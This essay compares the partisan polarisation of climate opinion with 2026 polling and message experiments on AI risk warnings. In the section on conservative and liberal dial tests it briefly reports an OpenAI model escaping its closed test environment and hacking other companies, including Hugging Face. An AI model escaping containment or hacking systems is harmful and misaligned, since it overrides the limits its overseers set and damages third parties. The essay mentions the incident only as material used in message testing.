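Climate change is a more worrying precedent than gun control for people who want to warn the public about AI. Gun owners had organised long before the 2013 campaign for background checks, but much of the opposition on climate among ordinary voters seems to have grown while campaigners were drawing attention to the danger.

In 1990 the House of Representatives voted 401 to 25 to extend the Clean Air Act to acid rain and other pollutants. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored the bill. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Guber (2017) uses him in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* to show how much Republican politicians' positions had changed. Republican voters' views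 also changed, though not at the same time.

### When the parties separated

Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each time, Gallup read respondents a list of environmental problems and asked how much they personally worried about each one. In 1990 Democrats, independents and Republicans gave almost the same answers about global warming and five other problems. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less than the rest, and by 2010 the difference was large.

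Guber combined the six answers into a score from 0 to 18 and held age, education, income, race and sex constant. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored about 1.0 point higher than a conservative Republican. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

Other poll questions date the split more closely than three polls a decade apart can. In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 76% and 41%. *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* cites a second Gallup series, in which the party gap in the share who worried "a great deal" grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017. Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula wrote the essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank.

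So voters probably began to divide by party between 1997 and 2000. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the autumn 1997 debate about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Guber reports that they found overall opinion had barely changed, but a party divide had started to form.

Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who believed that warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by six, so most of the gap that opened came from Democrats. If the parties were the same size, belief rose by 12 points across the two combined. That is partisan sorting but hardly a backfire, since the publicity, if it was the cause, gained far more believers than it lost. Most of the Republican decline seems to have come at the end of the period. Pew found that the share of Americans who saw "solid evidence" of warming fell from 77% in 2006,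 the year Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* was released, to 59% in 2010, mainly because Republicans had become more sceptical.

### How a party's position reaches its voters

A *party cue* is a signal from a party's leaders about which position its supporters should hold. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how cues work. Most people have no worked-out view on a distant subject like the climate. They pick up messages about it from the news, and those who follow politics closely pick up more. Voters who can tell which side a message comes from tend to accept it if it comes from their own and resist it otherwise.

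What publicity does therefore depends on whether the leaders agree. Suppose 60% of each party starts out worried about some danger, and let $r$ be the chance that a voter hears the debate about it. If the leaders of both parties warn of the danger, and everyone who hears them becomes worried, the worried share of each party is

$$0.6 + 0.4\,r.$$

The figure is 68% at $r = 0.2$ and 92% at $r = 0.8$. There is no party gap at any level of attention.

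Now suppose Republican leaders call the danger exaggerated, and every voter who hears the debate adopts their own party's line. The Democratic share is still $0.6 + 0.4r$, but the Republican share is $0.6(1-r)$, and the gap between them is

$$(0.6 + 0.4\,r) - 0.6\,(1-r) = r.$$

Raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 now widens the gap between the parties from 20 points to 80. The average across two equally sized parties falls only from 58% to 52%, so a pollster who looked at only the national figure would see little change.

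Real voters are less obedient than this, but the climate data have the same shape. In 2010 Democrats who said they understood global warming well were far more worried than Democrats who did not. Among Republicans, those who claimed a good understanding worried less. If both parties' leaders had been giving the same warning, knowledge should have raised worry on both sides. (People were rating their own understanding here, and Krosnick's earlier study had found more sorting among those who said they knew little.)

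Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. This is a reason to doubt that conservatives who follow the news distrust scientists in general. Tesler also compared periods, countries and the groups in an experiment, and found that opinion about global warming depended strongly on how common ideological cues were.

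All of this leaves open whether voters choose the party that shares their opinions or adopt the opinions of the party they already support. Campaigners generally hope for the first. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) with surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore attacked the idea. Few voters changed candidates over it. Mostly they learned their candidate's position and then adopted it.

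If Lenz is right, efforts to move votes by raising $w_{\text{AI}}$, the weight a voter gives to AI, may instead change voters' opinions on AI. For example, a voter who prefers candidate A on everything except AI might hear more about AI, learn A's position, and adopt it. She would then care more about the issue but vote as before.

### Did Democrats drive Republicans away?

Republican voters could have become sceptical of climate change by following Republican leaders or by recoiling from Democratic ones. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to determine which had happened. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They also used software to count messages from each party's politicians in news coverage, then compared the timing of those messages with changes in scepticism. Messages from Democrats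 were the most consistently associated with scepticism, including among Republicans. They wrote, as quoted by ZME Science (2020), that Democratic messages "lead, rather than follow, public opinion on this topic".

They then ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more doubt about it.

The counts in their essay for the Breakthrough Institute make this idea more plausible. Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of climate stories at some points, and 90 to 100% of their messages supported the science or climate action. Republican politicians appeared less often after 2001, eventually in under a tenth of stories, and during Bush's presidency less than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. A Republican who read the paper in 2007 would have struggled to tell what her own party thought, but Gore's position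 would have been clear to her. He featured in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts about climate change that year and in over half of Fox News Channel's stories. Around the time of the film, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him.

This would also explain why voters split before their leaders did. Jaffe (2018) points out that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed in 2008 on what global warming research implied. By then their voters were 35 points apart on whether warming had begun. Republicans who were simply following their party's leaders would have had no reason to change their views.

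The case is weaker than the essay's title suggests, though. Timing alone does not establish cause, and the years after 2006 also brought high energy prices and a deep recession. In Gallup's polls, worry about air and water pollution fell at about the same time as worry about global warming. Gore's film was not about air or water pollution, so at least part of the decline must have had another source, as Guber herself concludes.

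Merkley and Stecula's experiment is limited because they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and measured only immediate reactions. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested the cues that appear in everyday reporting and found that they barely change most people's policy views. Tiny effects could still add up over twenty years of headlines, but a one-off experiment can't show whether they do.

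### The industry's part

The better-known explanation is organised opposition. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a campaign by think tanks, companies and a few contrarian scientists to make the evidence look uncertain, with help from journalists who felt obliged to quote both sides.

Merkley and Stecula doubt that the campaign reached many voters. They found that people or groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often but expressed denial only 16% of the time. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from close to 45% around the Kyoto debate in 1997 to about 10% by 2014, while Republican voters were becoming more sceptical.

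But in the same figures, doubt was most prominent in 1997, about when voters began to divide by party. Conservative foundations had been organising for years by then, starting well over a decade before *An Inconvenient Truth*. Guber traces their mobilisation to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where the prospect of international environmental rules alarmed them, and to the fight over the treaty that became Kyoto.

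The industry and Gore could both have mattered, at different stages. A company that wants to stop a treaty doesn't need to persuade the public if it can persuade senators, and a count of news stories would miss that influence. Merkley and Stecula accept that the denial campaign may have affected Republican officeholders. By 2013 the League of Conservation Voters' average scores for Democrats and Republicans in Congress were more than 70 points apart. Republican voters could then have taken their scepticism from Republican politicians as well as from dislike of Gore, particularly in Obama's second term, when over 40% of Republican messages in the news opposed climate science or climate policy.

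Britain provides a partial test of whether publicity caused the split or only came before it. From 2006 to 2010, when Gore's film was drawing the most attention, Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats largely supported the same climate policies. That agreement weakened afterwards, as austerity and the UK Independence Party changed politics on the right. By 2015, Pew found that people on the left were more likely than those on the right to see climate change as a major threat in Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany, as well as in America. Gore can't be the main reason for the divide outside America, since he has never led a party in those countries.

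New Scientist calls Gore a "lightning rod" but says it goes too far to claim that he caused the polarisation. Guber writes only that it is "tempting to suggest" that he and other activists emboldened the opposition. Most likely, the fight over Kyoto started the division and publicity led by a Democrat widened it. If so, the division began with a costly policy, which opponents would have mobilised against however quietly its supporters had spoken about the danger.

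### Where AI stood in 2026

In early 2026, AI looked like climate change in 1990, a concern shared by both parties. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In October, Pew Research Center found that 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans.

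These two results measure different things, so together they don't show that AI became a party issue within months. A person can be just as worried about AI as her neighbour and still care more about immigration when she votes.

Democrats also called more issues very important in general. On average across Pew's 16 issues, 59% of Democratic voters and 46% of Republican voters chose "very important", a difference of 13 points (10 without the question on investigations into Trump). So more than half of the 20-point gap on AI may have little to do with AI. AI ranked ninth for Democrats and 12th for Republicans. By comparison, 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters called climate and environmental policy very important.

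A campaign faces a different problem when Republicans and Democrats disagree about policy than when they disagree only about how important an issue is. If Republican voters want safety tests for AI but don't base their votes on the issue, a Republican legislator is free to vote either way. If those voters come to oppose the tests, some may punish him for supporting the tests, which puts him in the position of the senators who feared gun owners.

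Most of the 2026 evidence on preferences shows the parties leaning the same way. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that majorities in both favored "significant" regulation. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger risk, with a reminder that strict rules might let China take the lead, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say limited regulation was the bigger risk. Fox News (2026) and Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) add questions about the public interest and a treaty on AI weapons.

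| Pollster (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | The same | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Verasight, April | AI needs significant regulation | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public interest comes first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
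| Voice of the People | Favour a treaty against autonomous AI weapons | 82% | 81% | 1 |
| Napolitan News Service, March | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | 42% | 48% | −6 |

The gaps are largest on questions about how much government should do. Guber reports that Stephen Klineberg and colleagues noticed something similar in older environmental polls. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried but differed more in their policy preferences, which pollsters often measured by asking about government spending or higher taxes. Some of Annenberg's gap of 22 to 24 points may therefore reflect the parties' disagreement about government, which existed long before AI.

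Quinnipiac University's September poll came closer to asking about votes. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favours stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. Quinnipiac's analyst, Tim Malloy, said the group included both Democrats and Republicans, though in different proportions. The question named no party, which makes it less useful for predicting votes in November. A Republican who prefers a candidate who favours guardrails may feel differently on learning that the candidate is a Democrat.

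The parties already disagreed on one topic, international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split could hurt campaigns for a global agreement on advanced AI. Yet 81% of Republicans favoured the weapons treaty in the table, so they may object more to the general idea of coordinating with other countries than to a specific ban.

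### Has the cue arrived?

Republican voters don't appear to have followed Trump in opposing AI regulation. He called warnings about AI a hoax and, as GZERO Media reports, signed orders for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and against state safety laws. Yet the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation rose from 53% to 58% between Annenberg's two surveys, which mostly interviewed the same people. With only about 500 Republicans, the rise could be noise, but there is no sign of a fall.

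One possible reason is that the cue hadn't reached many people. In September, 18% of likely voters had no view on which party they trusted more on AI and data centres. They may not have known where the parties stood either, and Zaller's mechanism works only if voters know this. Annenberg also finished interviewing on 19 July, so its figures don't cover the autumn campaign, when politicians talked about AI much more.

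The reaction could also depend on who is speaking. To test this directly, researchers would tell one random group of Republicans that Trump opposes mandatory safety tests, tell a second that Democratic leaders want them, and tell a third neither party's position. The polls in the table don't do this. They measure opinion before most respondents have been told which side their party expects them to take, so they probably overstate how durable the agreement between the parties is.

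### Seth Herd's warning and the reply to it

Seth Herd, who did academic research on cognitive biases before moving to AI safety, compared AI risk with climate change in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed journalists in early 2023. He expected more such scares and thought they would give people worried about AI a chance to persuade the public, but one they could easily waste. Using Guber's data, he argued that half the public became more sceptical about climate change as the evidence for it grew stronger. He wrote that the same must not happen with existential risk from AI.

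Herd doubts that evidence itself repels people. He blames motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one wants to believe, and the social rewards for agreeing with friends. Views about AI did not yet follow what he calls tribal lines, so he wanted campaigners to act before opinions hardened. He mostly advises speakers on their manner, urging them to show respect, give people time to think and avoid claiming too much certainty. An audience that hears "99% doomed", he argues, will assume the speaker is crazy and move on.

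The advice is sensible, but it addresses opinion backlash better than partisan sorting. If voters were reacting to the messenger's party, a humbler tone in Al Gore's film would not have helped much, but a different messenger might have. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change and varied its source. Attributing the appeal to Republican leaders or military leaders could make it more effective.

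Those who reject the climate comparison argue that AI divides each party internally. Among 2024 Trump voters, 42% said the benefits of developing AI outweigh the risks and 42% said the reverse, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Only 13% wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. Of the Trump voters who did not consider themselves part of the MAGA movement, 51% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of those who did.

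How little party told you about a person's view of AI is easy to work out. In Verasight's survey, 43% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the benefits of AI outweigh the harms. Pick one of each at random, and the chance that they disagree is

$$0.43 \times 0.47 + 0.57 \times 0.53 \approx 0.50.$$

Two randomly chosen Republicans also disagree about half the time, so a Republican would have been no more likely to agree with another Republican than with a Democrat. Opinion on climate change was very different by 2015, when 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming would arrive within their lifetimes. On that question, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would disagree 60% of the time, and two Democrats only 20% of the time.

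This is a fair description of 2026 but a weak forecast. In 1998, when 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought warming had begun, the same calculation for climate gives a 50% chance of disagreement, both for a Democrat paired with a Republican and for two Republicans. Climate also divided each party internally until the two parties moved apart. Parties are internally divided on an issue before voters sort by party, and that division may last for decades or end within a few years.

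AI might remain different from climate change if a Republican leader takes up regulation before the party settles on a position. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he was watching for a politician in either party who would do with AI what Trump had done with trade. If that person were a Democrat with Gore's standing among Republicans, the climate precedent would be much harder to dismiss.

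## Experiments: what people think after being told AI could end humanity

The effect of warnings on climate opinion is hard to isolate because the warnings, the treaty fight, the recession and Al Gore all reached voters within about a decade. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who reads the warning.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about AI's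 benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the tone was the same across topics.

The two political scientists were testing a complaint by some of AI's other critics that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column gives, roughly, the probability of a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

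| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
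| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The extinction headlines made people take catastrophe a little more seriously, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of its range. The best evidence of distraction, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of present harms, though only one of the three estimates remains statistically significant after the correction. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic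 Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is mildly good news for anyone who wants to warn the public, since the average reader's views moved towards the warning. But participants still rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms. The clearest gains came on a question about whether AI would cause "or be capable of causing" a harm, which a person could answer "yes" without expecting the harm to happen. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article reports only the risk ratings. If warnings convince more people of the risk without making AI a higher priority for them, the result may be more people like the quarter of voters in Jain's poll who expect extinction but rank AI below their top two issues.

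### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether campaign messages about extinction work better than messages about other subjects. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. In October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

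The researchers used *maximum difference scaling*. Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents did this 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. A message scored high if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling, and zero if they picked it equally often as each.

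Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is slightly overstated.

The method ranks messages well because respondents can't call everything compelling, but for the same reason it can't show whether a message works. Suppose that 2 people in 100 would write to their representative after reading nothing, 12 after a message about jobs, 11 after one about children and 10 after one about extinction. The extinction message would come last despite being well worth sending. It would also come last if it put people off and only one in 100 wrote. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so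 they could not tell these cases apart. They conclude that a movement based on catastrophic risk would probably be difficult to build "or even counterproductive". Their test supports the claim that it would be difficult, but provides no evidence on whether it would be counterproductive.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore frighten people without leading them to contact their representatives.

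Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction fared poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that readers raised their estimates of catastrophe on average, which counts slightly against the first explanation, since readers who wanted to avoid thinking about death might have lowered them.

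People mobilised by different messages may also ask for different things. A parent worried about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker worried about layoffs may want retraining, but neither policy does much about extinction. Suppose a jobs message brings in 300 activists, a fifth of whom will push for mandatory safety tests, and an extinction message brings in 100, four-fifths of whom will. The extinction message then yields more people who push for the tests, 80 compared with 60.

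Trippenbach and colleagues expect the overlap to be larger than that. After a chatbot-related suicide, legislators might require testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, and regulators could later use the same requirements against catastrophic risks. They accept that campaigns could also get no further than age restrictions.

### A warning about jobs and a real petition

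In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages about jobs in a controlled survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and that government should protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or one that mixed the two, and a control group read nothing. Respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue, so they paid more attention than most people pay to a leaflet.

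| Statement | Want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |

The optimistic and balanced statements caused the fall in willingness to sign, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, would be misleading if quoted against awareness campaigns. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, made people want intervention and had no clear effect on signing. With groups of this size, the 95% margin on the signing comparison is about 2.5 points.

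Battiston and colleagues also checked whether the statements hardened people's existing views. They had asked participants for their opinions of the technology beforehand, and found that the statements mostly weakened those opinions. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic, which is the opposite of opinion backlash. Political ideology made no significant difference.

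In some groups, though, the statements polarized people, shifting support from the balanced petition to the optimistic and pessimistic ones. This happened among people over 65, those outside work and education, those who disliked technology, and those in occupations highly exposed to AI. Battiston and colleagues compared many groups, so a few of these differences could be due to chance. But people over 65 vote more than younger people do, so researchers should repeat the test with enough of them to check the result.

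About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition. They could then sign a real petition on Change.org with a couple of clicks, but only about 3% of the sample did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Even a good measure of attitudes may predict behaviour poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people to change an opinion, sign a real petition or give money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. Providing information did not seem to help get people to act, although it helped change their minds. A conversation with a chatbot is not much like a leaflet or a speech, so the 19.7-point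 figure can't be applied to an awareness campaign. The missing correlation is a problem for almost every message test in this field, because most of them measure only attitudes.

More results on regulation may come from another trial about jobs, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), which the two Cornell University researchers registered in June 2026. They planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing workers or making them more productive, then measure their support for regulating AI. None of these researchers, whether they studied jobs or extinction, recorded whether anyone contacted a legislator or changed a vote.

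### The audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, compares the audience's answers to the same survey before and after the talk.

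Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's 20-point rise in one hour is partly an effect of the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the next range up. Kestin and Soares coded these as 50% and 70%, so a few people moving up one range can raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer.

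The people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down, but ten people are too few to draw any conclusions from.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, so people likely to find the idea of extinction from AI hysterical probably stayed away. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in 2023.

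With no control group, it's also hard to know why the people who came changed their answers. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous, and some may have thought harder about the question the second time. Kestin and Soares could easily have ruled out the second explanation by surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it.

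Forty people completed the first survey but not the second. If 23 of them had become less worried, as many people would have become less worried as more worried. More likely, most of them just didn't bother to take the second survey.

Still, the survey shows that an hour of argument, including objections, can raise the estimates of curious people who don't know the subject well. The argument repelled none of the newcomers there who answered the survey twice. Campaigners need such people as volunteers and donors, even if they are a poor sample of the electorate.

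### What people objected to in 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and then asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed and why. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations given by the 342 who disagreed.

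Thirty-six percent of them said other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Twenty-three percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Nine percent thought people would always control AI. Only 3%, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Many of these people were rejecting the comparison with nuclear war and might have accepted a law. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparing AI with other great threats might provoke a backlash, but said its data didn't show this happening. People also don't always know why they disagree with something.

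These reasons are now dated. In 2023 it was natural to say "not yet", and one respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. By the summer of 2026, campaigners could describe a real incident.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes how conservatives and liberals reacted to it. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious held one round at the end of July and another in mid-August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

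The July script told listeners to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped the closed environment where it was being tested and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

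Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it also changed the script between rounds. In August it admitted that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. So the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result fits Jain's view that people treat the danger as theoretical until they see it happen.

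In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives liked the specific rules better than the general idea of "more regulation". If voters in general respond the same way, a campaigner who wants safety tests might not need to convince them that AI could kill everyone.

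### Do warnings make people dig in?

The idea that persuasion backfires became well known largely through *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles in which a politician said something misleading, and added a correction to some copies. In one article, President George W. Bush's words suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and the correction reported that inspectors had found none. Conservative students who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons than those who did not. A correction about whether Bush's tax cuts had raised revenue also backfired among conservatives.

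Each experiment had fewer than 200 students, and the results were mixed. A correction about stem-cell research did not backfire among liberals, and in a second experiment the correction about weapons no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) covers five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose many of the issues because they expected people to be stubborn about them, but no correction backfired.

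Those studies concern facts, while a warning about AI is closer to a policy argument, so *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, is the better comparison. Guess and Coppock showed people evidence and arguments about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, on which many already held firm views. They found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions that should have favoured it.

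Nyhan himself came to agree with much of this. In a 2021 article, he wrote that researchers and journalists had exaggerated the original finding and that corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate.

The man in the first section, who reads a leaflet about extinction and turns against safety tests, is probably unusual. The AI experiments also suggest this, though their evidence is limited. When researchers do find people moving away from a message, as Merkley and Stecula did with Republicans and climate science, the cause seems to be who delivers it.

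### What 1,000 people in each group can reveal

Unusual people can still matter in politics, and an experiment can easily miss them. Take a typical design, with 1,000 people who read a warning, 1,000 who don't, and about 50% support for a safety law. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which is its typical random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.0224,$$

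or 2.24 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, about 4.4 points. If the researchers find no difference at all, the true effect could plausibly be a gain of four points or a loss of four.

Detecting an effect reliably takes more than that. If the true effect were exactly 4.4 points, random error would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the researchers need one of about

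$$(1.96+0.84)\times 2.24 \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

In the gun-control section's imaginary district, a fall in support from 70% to 65% was enough to cancel a campaign's whole gain. An experiment of this size would miss a fall like that about one time in three. To detect a two-point fall 80% of the time, it would need almost 10,000 people in each group. Among Republicans alone, with perhaps 300 in each group, it could reliably detect only a shift of 11 points or more.

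An average can also hide opposite shifts in opinion, even in a bigger sample. Here are invented results for a safety law.

| Answer | 1,000 who read nothing | 1,000 who read a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 100 | 100 |
| Somewhat support | 400 | 480 |
| No opinion | 200 | 80 |
| Somewhat oppose | 250 | 250 |
| Strongly oppose | 50 | 90 |

Support is 50% in the first group and 58% in the second. The eight-point gain is well outside the margin of error and would be valuable to a campaign.

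But suppose that, for every 1,000 readers, the warning gave 120 people with no opinion a mild preference for the law and turned 40 mild supporters into strong opponents. If 2% of the new supporters and half of the new opponents would change their vote over the law, a candidate who backs it would gain two or three votes and lose 20. That is a net loss of about 18 votes, even though the warning increased net support for the law.

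Another researcher might score the same answers from 5 for strong support to 1 for strong opposition and compare the averages. Both groups average 3.25, so she would report that the warning had no effect, where her colleague found a gain of eight points.

In this example, a researcher could catch the problem by reporting every answer separately, since the rise in strong opposition from 5% to 9% is larger than chance would normally produce. If there were ten new strong opponents instead of 40, strong opposition would rise only from 5% to 6%, which chance could easily produce. Those ten could still lose the candidate five votes, about twice as many as the new supporters add.

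### Repetition, replies and party labels

Nearly every participant in these studies read or heard a message once and answered questions immediately, whereas a campaign lasts for months. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference in demand for intervention. But if those respondents were spread evenly across the four groups, the 95% margin of error was about five points, so the follow-up could have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7-point gain.

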